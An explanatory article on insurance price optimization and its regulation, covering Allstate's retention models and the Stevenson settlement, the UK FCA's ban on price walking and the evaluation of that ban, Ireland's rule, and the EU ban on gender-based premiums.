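Maryland's regulators rejected the plan in May 2014, five months before their bulletin against price optimization. Geoffrey Cabin, one of the regulators, wrote in a letter to Allstate that the company was failing to limit increases in a way that treated customers with similar risks equally. A state spokesperson later said that Allstate withdrew the plan only after receiving the letter. Maryland's public records listed the plan as "withdrawn" and did not include the letter.

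Allstate used the "withdrawn" label in February 2015, when Louisiana's regulators asked whether other states had rejected the method. The company replied that no state had disapproved it and that the plan had been withdrawn in Maryland.

Florida's regulators objected to basing a driver's premium on their "modeled reaction to rate changes" and let Allstate withdraw its filing. Allstate also withdrew plans in Rhode Island and Louisiana after regulators there raised concerns. Officials in Utah and Colorado said they had made the company remove its retention models.

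Allstate also changed how it talked about the practice. In a 2011 filing for investors, it described its use of "pricing sophistication" and added, "We call this price optimization." In 2013 its chief executive, Thomas Wilson, credited price optimization with helping to keep customers. But when asked about the growing scrutiny from regulators at an investor conference in March 2015, an Allstate executive answered, "I don't know if it necessarily applies to Allstate." In some states the company replaced CGR with Table Assignment Number Group Rating, or TAN, which could also contain a retention model.

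In July 2016, eight months after the NAIC published its white paper, Allstate told Ohio's regulators it was using retention models in 23 states. Regulators in some of those states were unaware of it. Nevada's officials said that, to the best of their knowledge, Allstate had never used one there, and West Virginia's found no record of one, but Allstate insisted that both states' rating plans contained them. New Mexico's officials didn't know, because they had approved the filing without review, as they normally do. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary of Louisiana's insurance department, said regulators often don't know what goes into insurers' models, or even "half the models' names."

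As of 2020, public records still mentioned retention models in Allstate's plans in at least ten states: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Consumer Reports later urged Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois and Iowa, among other states, to act because they had no ban. Only Arkansas would explain why it allowed the models. Its spokesperson said the only customer groupings that state law bars are those based even partly on race, color, creed or national origin.

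### Allstate's defense

After Georgia rejected a TAN plan in 2019, Allstate replied with its main defense. The company denied that TAN was price optimization and said the term had no consistent definition. It argued that Georgia should approve the algorithm because regulators had already approved every variable in it. It also said the plan did not harm customers because it was revenue neutral, meaning the increases and decreases balanced out.

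Allstate's argument about variables doesn't address how the model uses them. A regulator who approves age as a rating factor accepts that age helps predict claims. A retention model can use age to predict whether someone will leave, and nobody has approved charging more for that. Piazza, describing the plan he had seen in Louisiana, objected less to the individual variables than to raising a customer's premium according to the chance that the customer would leave. Allstate's argument would therefore be a good answer to an input rule, but not much of an answer to an objective rule.

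The charge of unfair discrimination concerns differences between customers' premiums, so revenue neutrality is no defense against it either. Revenue neutrality would be relevant only if regulators had accused Allstate of charging excessive rates overall.

The Maryland plan wouldn't have been revenue neutral unless it had driven away enough customers. The 48,700 customers in the discount group would have saved a total of about $120,000 over six months. The 1,831 customers with large increases were each paying at least $1,883.97 and faced an increase of at least 9.5 percent, so their increases would have totaled more than $327,000. Small increases for another 42,191 customers would have added more. Many of Allstate's filings in other states did show an overall change of zero.

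Allstate made a better argument in its 2014 reply to the Consumer Federation of America, in which its lawyer Maria Doughty wrote that the personal factor brought "uniform, mathematical rigor" to something insurers had previously done by judgment. Insurers also have an ordinary reason to delay discounts. An insurer that phases in increases collects less than its risk model calls for, and it can make up the difference by phasing in decreases too. But Allstate could have been just as rigorous without a retention model by moving every customer the same fraction of the way to the indicated premium.

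### *Stevenson v. Allstate*

The longest dispute over Allstate's pricing took place in California, which lets car insurers use only a limited list of rating factors that doesn't include sensitivity to price. In February 2015 the state's insurance department told any insurer whose rating plan had factors based on price optimization to file a new plan within six months. Allstate did not file one. That August, Andrea Stevenson, an Allstate customer for more than 25 years, sued the company on behalf of its California policyholders. She alleged that it charged some customers more than others with the same risk because they would tolerate the higher price.

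In March 2016 the federal court put the case on hold and asked the state's insurance commissioner to investigate. The court had also ruled, as Carlton Fields noted, that price optimization injures the customers whose rates it affects, so Stevenson's central complaint was still pending during the delay. The commissioner ordered a public inquiry in April 2018. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, joined the inquiry and hired its own actuary, Allan Schwartz.

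Schwartz and Edward Cimini, an actuary from the insurance department, filed written testimony in October 2021. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* reported the following February that both had concluded Allstate engaged in price optimization. But they described a simpler method than the one in Maryland. They said Allstate had given some customers smaller discounts than the costs justified. Cimini pointed to drivers with more than 39 years of experience, whom he considered unlikely to shop around. Schwartz pointed to customers who qualified for a discount for good driving or for holding several policies.

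If they were right, Allstate did not need a variable that measured loyalty. Driving experience and a clean record are legitimate rating factors that also identify customers who tend to stay, so the company could use them for ratebook optimization and leave the demand model out of the filing. Harvey Rosenfield, who founded Consumer Watchdog, said Allstate had used what it knew about price elasticity and "figured out a pretty straightforward way of doing it without saying so".

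According to Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update*, Schwartz put the total overcharge at about $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021. The group counted more than 4.3 million separate overcharges, which works out to about $237 each. It said internal documents showed that Allstate had considered price elasticity in making these decisions. Outsiders had little chance to check this, at least at the time. Lowery (2022), in *Expert Testifies Allstate Overcharged Some Policyholders Total of Nearly $1B*, noted that the public version of Cimini's testimony left out the reasons for his conclusion.

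Allstate denied that it had ever used price optimization in California and pointed out that the department had approved its rates. Allstate's *Respondents' Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance* added that Consumer Watchdog had challenged the same rating plans in 2011 and that Schwartz had spent more than 100 hours reviewing them. Consumer Watchdog and the department accepted the plans in July 2012, after Allstate made some changes.

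This history somewhat weakens the case against Allstate. If the overcharges were visible in the rates, Schwartz and the department either missed them or thought them acceptable. But the internal documents that Consumer Watchdog relied on came to light only later, through the legal proceedings. A reviewer in 2012 could have seen a rather small discount and assumed it reflected actuarial judgment. If so, the approval is weak evidence about whether Allstate priced on loyalty, because a rate filing reveals so little.

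Allstate also accused its opponents of stretching the definition of price optimization. In 2015 the department had defined it as any method that takes account of how willing one person or group is to pay more than others. Stevenson's lawyers later expanded it to include the use of any characteristic unrelated to risk. Allstate's objection to the lawyers' version was reasonable, because that version could cover pricing decisions unrelated to willingness to pay. Because the two sides used different definitions, Allstate could deny using price optimization even as its opponents alleged it.

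### A settlement that did not depend on intent

The parties agreed to mediation in early 2022, a few months before a scheduled hearing. On May 22, 2024, the federal court approved a $25 million settlement, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024), a notice from Tycko & Zavareei, one of the law firms that represented the policyholders. Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, but it filed a new rating plan for California and agreed not to use price optimization for private car insurance there.

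More than 1.2 million policyholders shared the money, so the average payment was at most about $21 before any legal fees. The settlement was about 2.4 percent of Schwartz's estimate, though the two figures may not cover the same customers and years. An insurer that expected to pay such a small fraction of the alleged overcharge would have little financial reason to avoid the practice.

The settlement class, which determined which customers would be compensated, covered policyholders for whom Allstate had selected a rating factor higher than both the current factor and the indicated one. This definition avoided the question of whether Allstate had considered willingness to pay, which the two sides had disputed for years. Answering that question would have required establishing what Allstate's actuaries knew and why they chose particular numbers.

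Suppose an insurer multiplies the premiums of safe drivers by 0.80, and new claims data indicate that 0.75 would be more accurate. If it selects 0.78, safe drivers still pay more than the data justify, but the insurer can say that it is phasing in a bigger discount. If it selects 0.83, it has made the discount smaller when the data called for a bigger one, so phasing in can't explain the choice. Phasing in also can't explain a selection of 0.83 when the current factor is 0.75 and the data indicate 0.80, because 0.83 is past the indicated factor. Anyone who has the current, indicated and selected factors can check this without reading internal emails or questioning actuaries.

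A factor above both numbers doesn't prove that the insurer was pricing on loyalty. There may be too little claims data to trust the indicated value, or the insurer may have smoothed its factors so that drivers with 39 and 40 years of experience pay similar amounts. Under the test, the insurer has the burden of giving such a reason.

A more serious weakness is that the test misses any overcharge that falls between the two numbers. Applied to whole premiums, it would have missed the overcharges in Maryland. The customer who was due a discount of more than $4,300 would have received $5.83, which still moves the premium toward the indicated one. The NAIC's suggestion that prices should move toward the indicated price without passing it has the same gap. To close it, a regulator would also have to set a minimum speed, for example by requiring insurers to complete any transition within three renewals.

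Farmers Insurance settled a similar California case for $15 million, according to Mehri & Skalet's *Insurance Price Optimization Litigation*. A Los Angeles court approved the settlement in August 2020, with the money going to long-term policyholders. Farmers had argued that customers can't sue over state-approved rates. In 2019, an Illinois appeals court rejected a similar defense in another case against Allstate, holding that it doesn't apply to car insurance there.

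Shortly after The Markup published its analysis in 2020, Allstate customers in Texas sued over a cruder method. They alleged that the company kept existing customers in "closed" groups of policies and sold nearly identical coverage to new customers in "open" groups, where premiums were generally lower. The case was ongoing in early 2022. This method requires no retention model or personal factor, because the insurer only has to keep existing customers from getting the price it offers new ones.

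## The British ban on charging loyal customers more

The Allstate customers in Texas complained about a gap between what old and new customers paid. Since January 1, 2022, Britain has regulated that gap directly by limiting what insurers can quote home and motor customers at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British insurers treat customers, wrote the rule after studying the market for two years.

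### What the FCA found

The study was about price walking, which means raising a customer's price at successive renewals because the customer stays, not because the risk has grown. In September 2018 the charity Citizens Advice complained to Britain's competition authority about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance. The FCA opened its study the next month.

In an interim report a year later, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) estimated that 6 million policyholders had paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. The final report confirmed the main findings in September 2020. For a typical motor risk, new customers paid £285 on average and customers who had stayed more than five years paid £370, according to the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP)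 remedies Technical Annex* (2025).

Insurers often sold to new customers at a discount, sometimes below cost, and recovered the loss at later renewals. Their pricing models often calculated how many renewals it would take to reach the target margin. For products they no longer sold, insurers tended to know little about the customers and could use a very simple method, applying the same increase to all of them every year.

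The FCA considered whether customers were knowingly paying extra to avoid the trouble of switching. It asked people how much they would need to save to switch, and found no sign that those who most disliked switching paid higher margins. It did find that home insurance customers who preferred a trusted brand paid more. But the customers who paid the highest margins were, on average, the least aware of how insurers set prices. In home insurance, customers who seemed unaware paid margins 6 percentage points higher than other customers. In motor insurance the difference was only 1 point, which is weak evidence.

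Awareness affects whether competition can make up for price walking. If insurers can tell which customers will be profitable later, they should compete for them with initial discounts large enough to offset the higher prices that follow. The FCA saw little sign that less aware customers got better prices than others when they first bought a policy. Later, these customers had no reason to look for another offer, because they thought they already had a good one.

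Much of what loyal customers overpaid seems to have gone on the discounts, advertising and commission that insurers used to take customers from one another, rather than into profit. Home insurers made an average profit of £8 per policy from the insurance itself, and £25 once the FCA included sources such as add-ons and investment income. For motor insurers, the figures were £2 and £47. Attracting new customers cost the industry £2.3 billion a year. Customers also valued the time and effort they spent searching and switching at about £40 a year per policy.

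Insurers also made it harder for customers to leave. Every insurer in the sample offered automatic renewal, usually as the default. Most made customers telephone to cancel it, even if they had bought the policy online. Some insurers blamed price increases on rising costs or taxes in their renewal letters, but none of the letters that the FCA reviewed mentioned that an introductory discount had ended or that customers could negotiate.

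### Why the FCA left price optimization legal

In 2019 the FCA was considering a ban on optimizing margins by how likely a customer was to renew, similar to the American bans. It was also considering banning automatic renewal, or having customers who paid high prices moved automatically to cheaper products. By its final report it had decided against stopping optimization altogether, saying this "could lead to less effective competition and worse consumer outcomes overall". Willis Towers Watson (2020), the successor to the consultancy that had described its demand models to the NAIC, quoted this passage and called it effectively an endorsement of price optimization. That overstates the FCA's support, since the same report proposed to ban charging loyal customers more, one of the most common results of optimization.

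The FCA argued that price differences can strengthen or weaken competition. An insurer that can charge different prices can offer a discount to a rival's customers without cutting the price for everyone else, and a uniform price would take that discount away from people who shop around. The harm comes when insurers charge more to people who don't realize they could pay less.

A rule limiting which rating factors insurers could use would have had trouble separating pricing based on risk from pricing based on loyalty. Age helps to predict claims, but it was also the characteristic most closely correlated with how long customers stayed. Motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 or over for more than four. The insurers in the study used anywhere from fewer than 50 to more than 400 rating factors. Comparing a renewal price with a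 new customer's price avoids having to decide what each factor is for.

The FCA also declined to cap premium increases or prescribe which risk factors insurers use. An insurer whose claims costs rise can still raise everyone's price.

### How the rule works

An insurer cannot quote a renewing customer more than the equivalent new business price, which is the price it would offer that person as a new customer through the same sales channel. The insurer calculates this limit on the day it prepares the renewal notice. For example, if a driver bought a policy through a price comparison website, and the insurer would now quote £400 on that website to a new customer with the same car, address and record, it can charge the driver at most £400 to renew. If the driver has had an accident, the limit goes up. The final rules, in the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), require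 insurers to take account of new information about a customer's risk whether it raises or lowers the price.

An insurer could easily get around a limit on the headline price by giving new customers something else of value. In an online experiment by the FCA, people had more trouble working out the long-term price of a policy when it came with cash or an equivalent. The rules therefore count shopping vouchers, cashback, a free month and free add-ons as part of the new customer's price. An insurer can still give new customers a toy, a carbon offset or a chance to win back the premium without offering the same to existing customers. The limit also covers arrangement fees, add-ons sold with the policy and the interest rate on monthly payments.

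Insurers may charge a renewing customer less than the limit for any reason, including loyalty, so they can phase in price increases for existing customers but not price cuts. Once new customers can get a lower price, existing customers must get it at their next renewal. Under this rule, Allstate could have held back its Maryland customers' discounts only by also withholding the lower prices from new customers with the same risk.

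An insurer might try to avoid the comparison by having no new customers, as Allstate allegedly did with its "closed" groups in Texas. The FCA treats a product as closed if new customers make up no more than 15 percent of its active policies, or 7.5 percent if it has been on sale for at least five years. A product that sells more than 10,000 policies a year to new customers is never closed. For a closed product, the insurer must use the new customer's price for its closest open product. If it has no similar product, it still must not systematically charge customers more for having stayed longer.

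The rules also forbid insurers from organizing their business in ways that defeat the ban's purpose, such as moving customers to a new company mainly to raise their prices. The part of the price that risk doesn't explain must not be systematically higher for longer-standing customers. Insurers should also tell the FCA if they plan to use factors so closely correlated with length of stay that long-standing customers might pay more, but the rules don't ban these proxies outright.

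Customers gained the right to cancel automatic renewal by any method they could have used to buy the policy. The right applies to most general insurance, not just home and motor. The FCA excluded health and pet insurance because a customer who let a policy lapse by mistake could lose cover for existing conditions.

To enforce the pricing rule, the FCA collects data each year on what customers pay according to how long they have been with their insurer. A named senior manager must also attest each year that the insurer has complied and does not discriminate against long-standing customers, or explain why they can't. The FCA said it would seek to hold both the firm and that manager to account if it found price walking. In June 2025, it began consulting on scrapping the attestation form to reduce paperwork.

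### Prices before and after the rule

The FCA's economists published *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* in July 2025 (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025). They collected policy records from the start of 2019 to March 2024 for about a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers. These insurers had about 80 percent of the home market and 57 percent of the motor market.

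| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Home, extra paid by existing customers | £95.38 | £49.17 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Motor, extra paid by new customers | £20.76 | £109.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between new and existing customers' prices almost halved because new customers paid more. The average price for existing customers fell by only 49 pence. They may still have benefited, because their prices might well have risen a lot without the rule. The expected cost of claims per home policy rose by 49 percent, although insurers supplied this figure for fewer of the earlier policies.

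In motor insurance, new customers were already paying slightly more than existing ones, and the gap grew to five times its previous size. The FCA counts this as a success because existing motor customers are much cheaper to insure, partly because they tend to have more driving experience. Suppose a new customer costs £400 to insure and an existing customer costs £300. If both pay £440, the insurer earns £40 from the new customer and £140 from the existing one. If the insurer instead earns £40 from each, the existing customer pays £340, which is £100 less than the new customer pays.

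The rule was meant to equalize what customers pay relative to their risk, so margins are a better measure of its success than prices. This is why a narrower price gap in one market and a wider one in the other can both count as success. Before 2022, average margins rose with each year a customer stayed. Afterwards they still rose, but much less steeply, in both home and motor insurance. This is the best evidence that the rule reduced price walking, though it does not show whether customers as a whole paid less.

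### Did customers save money overall?

The economists had to estimate what prices would have been without the rule. Because the rule covered every firm, they could not use the usual method of comparing firms covered by a rule with firms that are not. Instead, they compared policies by how much the rule should have affected them. They sorted policies into about 15,000 groups with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group with enough data, they estimated how steeply margins in 2021 rose with the time a customer had stayed, after accounting for factors such as age and location. They then checked whether prices changed differently after January 2022 in the groups where margins had risen more steeply.

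The model was

price = group effect + month effect + β × (price walking before the rule) × (1 from January 2022, 0 before).

The group effect accounts for lasting differences between groups, and the month effect accounts for anything that changed all prices together, such as general inflation. A negative β means that prices in groups where insurers had walked prices more fell relative to prices in other groups.

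For motor insurance, β was −247. The economists multiplied this by the fall in average price walking and estimated an effect of −£6.63 per policy (95 percent confidence interval −£12.59 to −£0.68), a saving of a little over 1 percent of the average motor premium. These figures imply that, for each year a customer stayed, the margin rose by about 2.7 percentage points of the price more before the rule than after it. In home insurance, they found no statistically significant effect on the average price. One possible reason is that competition is weaker there, since the ten largest insurers have about 80 percent of the home market and 65 percent of the motor market.

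The motor result is fragile. The FCA's technical annex reports four other versions of the analysis, which treated extreme prices differently, added controls or measured price walking more simply. All four gave a negative effect for motor customers as a whole, but none was statistically significant. According to the annex, the margin of error may also be understated, because the calculation treats each group's price walking as known when it is an estimate.

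A more basic problem is that the method measures relative changes between groups. Suppose the rule led insurers to raise prices by £5 in groups with a lot of price walking and by £12 in groups with none. The model would show a saving, although every customer paid more. This could happen if insurers that had to cut some renewal prices raised other prices to compensate, or if firms that had never walked prices raised theirs because they faced less competition from discounts. The economists recognized that they couldn't rule this out. On the other hand, many insurers changed their prices before the deadline, which would make the estimate too small.

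The results for new customers are also puzzling. The annex finds that new motor customers' prices fell in groups with above-average price walking compared with other groups, and by more than existing customers' prices did. The rule should have raised new customers' prices most in those groups, because their insurers had the largest discounts to withdraw. The sales channel may be part of the explanation. Price comparison websites accounted for 42 percent of policies in groups with above-average price walking and 5 percent in the rest. If prices on those websites were already following a different path, the difference could appear in the estimates as an effect of the rule. Price trends before 2022 were similar, which is reassuring, but they might have diverged during the high inflation that followed even without the rule.

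From the central estimate, Chan and colleagues calculated a saving of £184.9 million a year across 27.9 million motor policies. Over ten years, with later savings discounted at 3.5 percent a year, the total is about £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had forecast savings of £2.5 billion in motor insurance and £4.2 billion overall. The overall forecast was £3.7 billion until the FCA found an error in its code, according to its *General insurance pricing practices market study*. The central estimate for motor is therefore about two-thirds of the forecast, if the effect lasts ten years, and the data have not shown the forecast savings in home insurance.

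### Compliance costs and excesses

Small insurers reported spending an average of £5.0 million to set up the changes, against a forecast of £2.2 million. Large insurers spent £6.3 million, less than the £9.4 million forecast. Running costs were higher than expected for both, at £0.8 million a year for small insurers and £1.2 million for large ones. These averages come from six small and five large firms that volunteered the information. Firms with high costs may have been keener to report them, so the figures probably overstate the cost to a typical insurer.

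An insurer that earns less from renewals could also make its policies less generous. The clearest sign of this is in motor insurance, where compulsory excesses, the part of a claim that the customer has to pay, rose after the rule took effect. If one customer in ten claims each year, a £66 increase in the excess would cancel out the average premium saving of £6.63. Chan and colleagues did not establish that the rule caused excesses to rise, and repair costs were rising at the same time. But they left excesses out of the estimated savings, so the true benefit could be smaller.

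On other measures of quality, average claim payments were stable, and the maximum payout rose for most home insurance customers. The economists did not find that insurers had generally removed features such as legal cover or windscreen repair. However, the comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies almost tripled after the rule came in. A quarter of the insurers in the FCA's sample did not sell such policies, so the sample may have missed part of this change.

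### Errors, segments and new brands

The FCA investigated insurers whose data showed margins rising the longer customers stayed, or whose customers complained about renewal increases. Most of the breaches it found were pricing errors, such as a computer system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. A few insurers had misunderstood the rules, but the FCA found no evidence that they had done so deliberately.

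The best-known case involves Direct Line, one of Britain's largest home and motor insurers. In 2023 it disclosed that it had misapplied the rules by miscalculating the equivalent new business price for some customers. It agreed to review renewals since January 2022 and repay the customers it had overcharged, at an estimated cost of £30 million. The agreement came less than two years after the rule took effect, whereas Andrea Stevenson's lawsuit against Allstate took almost nine. Direct Line owed customers the difference between their renewal price and the equivalent new business price, whether or not it had meant to overcharge them.

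In many other cases, the FCA accepted that margins could rise the longer customers stayed without any breach. Suppose an insurer starts with 100 bargain hunters, who each earn it £20 a year, and 100 customers who chose it for its brand, who each earn it £60. Half the bargain hunters renew each year, compared with 80 percent of the brand customers. After three renewals, about 12 bargain hunters and 51 brand customers are left, and the average margin has risen from £40 to £52. The insurer still earns the same margin on each remaining customer, and each pays what a similar new customer would pay.

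The rule is therefore weaker than a requirement to charge the same price to customers who cost the same to insure. If an insurer could predict from a first quote request who would stay loyal and who would shop around, it could charge the loyal customer more from the start and at every renewal, even if both cost the same. New customers often compare quotes, which limits this to some extent, because even someone who would later stay loyal may reject an expensive first quote. About two-thirds of the motor policies in the later part of the FCA's sample came through price comparison websites.

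Insurers may also have kept discounts for new customers by selling under several brands. Chan and colleagues describe a strategy called brand cycling, in which an insurer prices one brand cheaply until it has attracted enough customers, then raises the price for new and existing customers alike. The brand stops growing, but many of its customers stay, and the insurer offers its next round of discounts under another brand. Each brand complies with the limit on renewal prices, but the customers who stay pay more than they would if they switched to the insurer's cheaper brand.

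Tiered pricing works in a similar way. An insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" and introduces a cheaper "Bronze" policy with less cover to attract new customers. The cheaper policy may simply give people a useful choice, especially when household budgets are tight. To tell whether the insurer is avoiding the rule, the FCA would have to ask why it created the policy, and the rule otherwise doesn't require questions about intent. The FCA says it judges these strategies case by case, and the evaluation doesn't estimate how common they are.

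### The objection that the rule raised prices

During the consultation, many respondents warned that people who shopped around, including young drivers and people on low incomes, would pay more. The FCA agreed that some prices would rise, but argued that many of the discounts for new customers were unsustainable and that loyal customers were paying for them. The average price for new customers then rose by 26 percent in home insurance and 24 percent in motor. The rule probably caused some of that increase, since withdrawing discounts from new customers is one of the two ways an insurer can comply.

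The claim that the rule raised prices for customers as a whole has less support. Average prices rose 5 percent in home insurance and 12 percent in motor insurance between the two periods in the evaluation, but the earlier period included the pandemic, when people drove less and made fewer claims. Repair costs later climbed quickly, and insurers reported that paint prices rose 16 percent and spare parts 11 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2023. After adjusting for general inflation, premiums in 2022 and 2023 were similar to those before the rule. In the first three months after the rule took effect, when costs had had less time to change, average prices fell 6 percent in motor insurance and 7 to 12 percent across types of home insurance.

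The evaluation doesn't show who gained and who lost, because its data covered policies and included little about the people who held them. A customer who had overpaid for years might be an elderly person who found comparison websites hard to use, or a wealthy person who didn't care about saving £100. Some of the shoppers who lost their discounts may have needed them. In the 2019 study, customers with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins for combined buildings and contents insurance, which suggests that the rule helped some poorer households. But that was an average, and poorer people who switched every year may still have lost money.

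### Ireland's alternative

Ireland banned price walking in July 2022, six months after Britain, but its central bank let insurers keep their discounts for new customers. From the second renewal onwards, an insurer may not charge a home or private motor customer more than it would charge an equivalent customer renewing for the first time.

Suppose an insurer charges a new customer £300 and would charge £400 without the discount. In Ireland, it can charge £400 at the first renewal, but must keep to that price at later renewals unless the risk or its general prices change. In Britain, it would have to offer the existing customer £300 too, or stop offering that price to new customers. The Irish rule keeps the discounts that British shoppers lost, while still preventing insurers from charging a little more each year to customers who don't notice. The insurer also has some reason to keep the first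 renewal price reasonable, because the customer shopped around only a year earlier and may do so again.

The drawback is that Irish customers still have to switch every year to get the best price. Some insurers had asked the FCA to allow similar discounts, with an estimate of later prices and a clear warning that the discount was temporary. The FCA refused because it thought these discounts distorted competition and made the long-term price hard to judge. It also hoped people would spend less time switching and insurers would spend less on attracting them.

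That hope has not clearly been met. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who left their insurer each year went from 26 to 25 percent in home insurance and from 39 to 40 percent in motor. Long-standing customers left less often and newer ones more often, as the FCA had predicted from fairer renewal prices and easier cancellation. But the economists had no data on how much time people spent searching, and rising prices in 2023 pushed some customers out of the market. If customers are still switching about as much as before, ending the discounts has so far produced less of the benefit that was supposed to justify the cost to shoppers.

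## The European ban on pricing by gender

The British and Irish rules restrict how prices can differ between customers, but let insurers use almost any data to set them. The European Union's rule instead bars insurers from using a customer's gender to set prices, but doesn't require men and women to pay the same on average.

Gender helps to predict claims, unlike a customer's reluctance to switch. The economics consultancy Oxera notes in *Risk based pricing* that young men make more and larger motor claims than young women. The ban therefore makes risk models less accurate, which European law accepts for the sake of equal treatment.

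### The exemption for insurers

The European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) prohibits sex discrimination in the sale of goods and services. Article 5(1) barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals in contracts signed after December 21, 2007. Article 5(2) let governments decide before that date to allow proportionate differences where relevant and accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in assessing risk. Governments that did so had to ensure that the data were published and updated, and had to review their decision after five years, but they were not required to end the exemption then.

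Before the ban, every member state allowed gender pricing in life insurance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011). France, Germany, Italy and Ireland also allowed it in car insurance, but Belgium and the Netherlands did not, so the ban changed car insurance prices only in some countries.

The exemption never covered pregnancy and maternity. Article 5(3) stops insurers from charging women more because of pregnancy or maternity costs, however good the data. Britain has applied this rule since December 2008, and it covers the 26 weeks after a birth, according to *Gender discrimination and insurance*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

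### What the Court objected to

Belgium had used the exemption only for life insurance. In June 2008 a consumer organization, Test-Achats, and two men asked the country's Constitutional Court to annul the law that allowed this. *Injustice by Generalization*, a commentary on the case, says the men felt discriminated against because they paid more for life insurance than women of the same age. The Belgian court had no power to strike down part of a directive, so it asked the European Court of Justice whether Article 5(2) was valid.

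An advocate general gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Advocate General Kokott (2010) recommended striking down the exemption. She didn't dispute that women live longer on average or that men cause more serious accidents. But life expectancy also depends on work, diet, drug use and exercise, which insurers find harder to record and verify. She concluded that insurers were using sex as a "substitute criterion" for these factors, partly for convenience.

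Kokott compared pricing by gender to charging people different premiums for medical insurance because the risk of skin cancer varies with skin color. She thought that would clearly be unacceptable, and she saw no reason for the law to protect people less against sex discrimination than against race discrimination. She also did not accept that higher premiums for some customers could justify the exemption.

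The Court ruled on narrower grounds on March 1, 2011, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. The Council had argued that equal treatment applies only to people in comparable situations, and that men and women are not in comparable situations if their risks differ. The Court replied that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question. This directive's purpose was equal premiums for men and women, and its preamble described the opt-out as an exemption from that rule. The directive therefore already treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes.

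The Court accepted that lawmakers could introduce equal premiums gradually. But Article 5(2) let countries keep unequal premiums indefinitely, which worked against the directive's aim, so the Court declared that provision invalid from December 21, 2012.

The Court struck down Article 5(2) even though the provision already required accurate data, so insurers could not have saved gender pricing with better evidence about men's and women's claims. An insurer can answer a regulator's objection to price optimization by proving that a price difference reflects cost, but after *Test-Achats*, such proof no longer helps an insurer that uses gender directly.

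Solicitors Journal complained of the judgment's "meagre and inadequate reasoning", and the complaint has some merit. The judges took the directive's purpose from Article 5(1) and used it to strike out an exception in the next paragraph, which the same lawmakers had adopted at the same time. Those lawmakers may just as well have wanted equal premiums except where risks differed.

The reasoning also limits the ruling's scope. According to Kokott, the Council could have left insurance out of the directive altogether. The Commission adds in its guidelines that the ruling doesn't affect pricing by age or disability, because it addressed only gender, where lawmakers had already found men and women comparable.

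### What insurers may still do

The ban applies only to new contracts. The Commission considers a contract new if the policy would otherwise have expired, but not if the policy renews automatically under its existing terms. Kokott had wanted the rule to cover existing contracts too, after a three-year transition.

Because the ban left out existing policies, customers could choose whether to switch. A man paying a high premium on an old life insurance policy might save money by moving to a new one priced equally for men and women, while a woman paying a low premium would do better to keep hers. Men would then make up a larger share of new policyholders than of the insurer's old customers, and the equal premium would have to rise.

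Insurers may still collect gender and use it to calculate reserves, monitor their mix of customers and negotiate with reinsurers. They may also use it to interpret medical information, since a family history of breast cancer indicates a different risk for a woman than for a man. They may aim advertising at one sex, but they generally can't refuse to sell a policy to the other.

The most important permission lets insurers use factors that correlate with gender if they are, in the Commission's words, "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission was applying the directive's rule that a neutral factor that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In the Commission's examples from car insurance, insurers may charge more for a powerful engine even though men tend to drive more powerful cars,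 but they may not charge by a driver's height or weight.

The second example was more plausible than it sounds. A few days before the judgment, *You want car insurance?* (The Times, 2011) discussed finger length and foot size as possible substitutes for gender. It reported a quote of about £1,500 to insure a 20-year-old daughter and estimated £2,300 for a son, so an insurer had a lot to gain from guessing a driver's gender correctly.

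### How gender returns through occupation

Suppose young men cost an insurer £1,000 a year on average and young women £600, and occupation has no effect of its own, so a male nurse costs the same as a male builder. If the insurer covers equal numbers of men and women and ignores its expenses and margin, a single price for everyone is £800.

The insurer's model may still use occupation after it stops using gender. If one occupation is 95 percent women, its average cost is 0.95 × £600 + 0.05 × £1,000 = £620. If another is 98 percent men, its average cost is £992. The difference of £372 is real and appears in the claims records, so the insurer charges for it. Pricing by occupation therefore reproduces 93 percent of the original £400 difference without using gender.

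The general formula is

price(x) = P(man | x) × cost(man, x) + P(woman | x) × cost(woman, x),

where x is everything the insurer is allowed to use, and P(man | x) is the chance that a customer with those characteristics is a man. The price is an average of the male and female costs, weighted by the chance of each. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) calls it the "unawareness" price and points out that complex models often infer the missing characteristic implicitly while fitting the data. Nobody has to program the inference.

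Competition also pushes insurers toward this price. If one insurer kept charging everyone £800, a rival could offer £620 to people in the mostly female occupation and take those customers. The first insurer would be left with a higher share of men, and £800 would no longer cover its costs.

Several variables that are each weak predictors of sex can together predict it well. Suppose 75 percent of men and 25 percent of women have some characteristic. A customer with it has a 75 percent chance of being a man and pays £900. If such characteristics are independent within each sex, a customer with two of them has a 90 percent chance of being a man and pays £960, and a customer with three has a 96 percent chance and pays £986.

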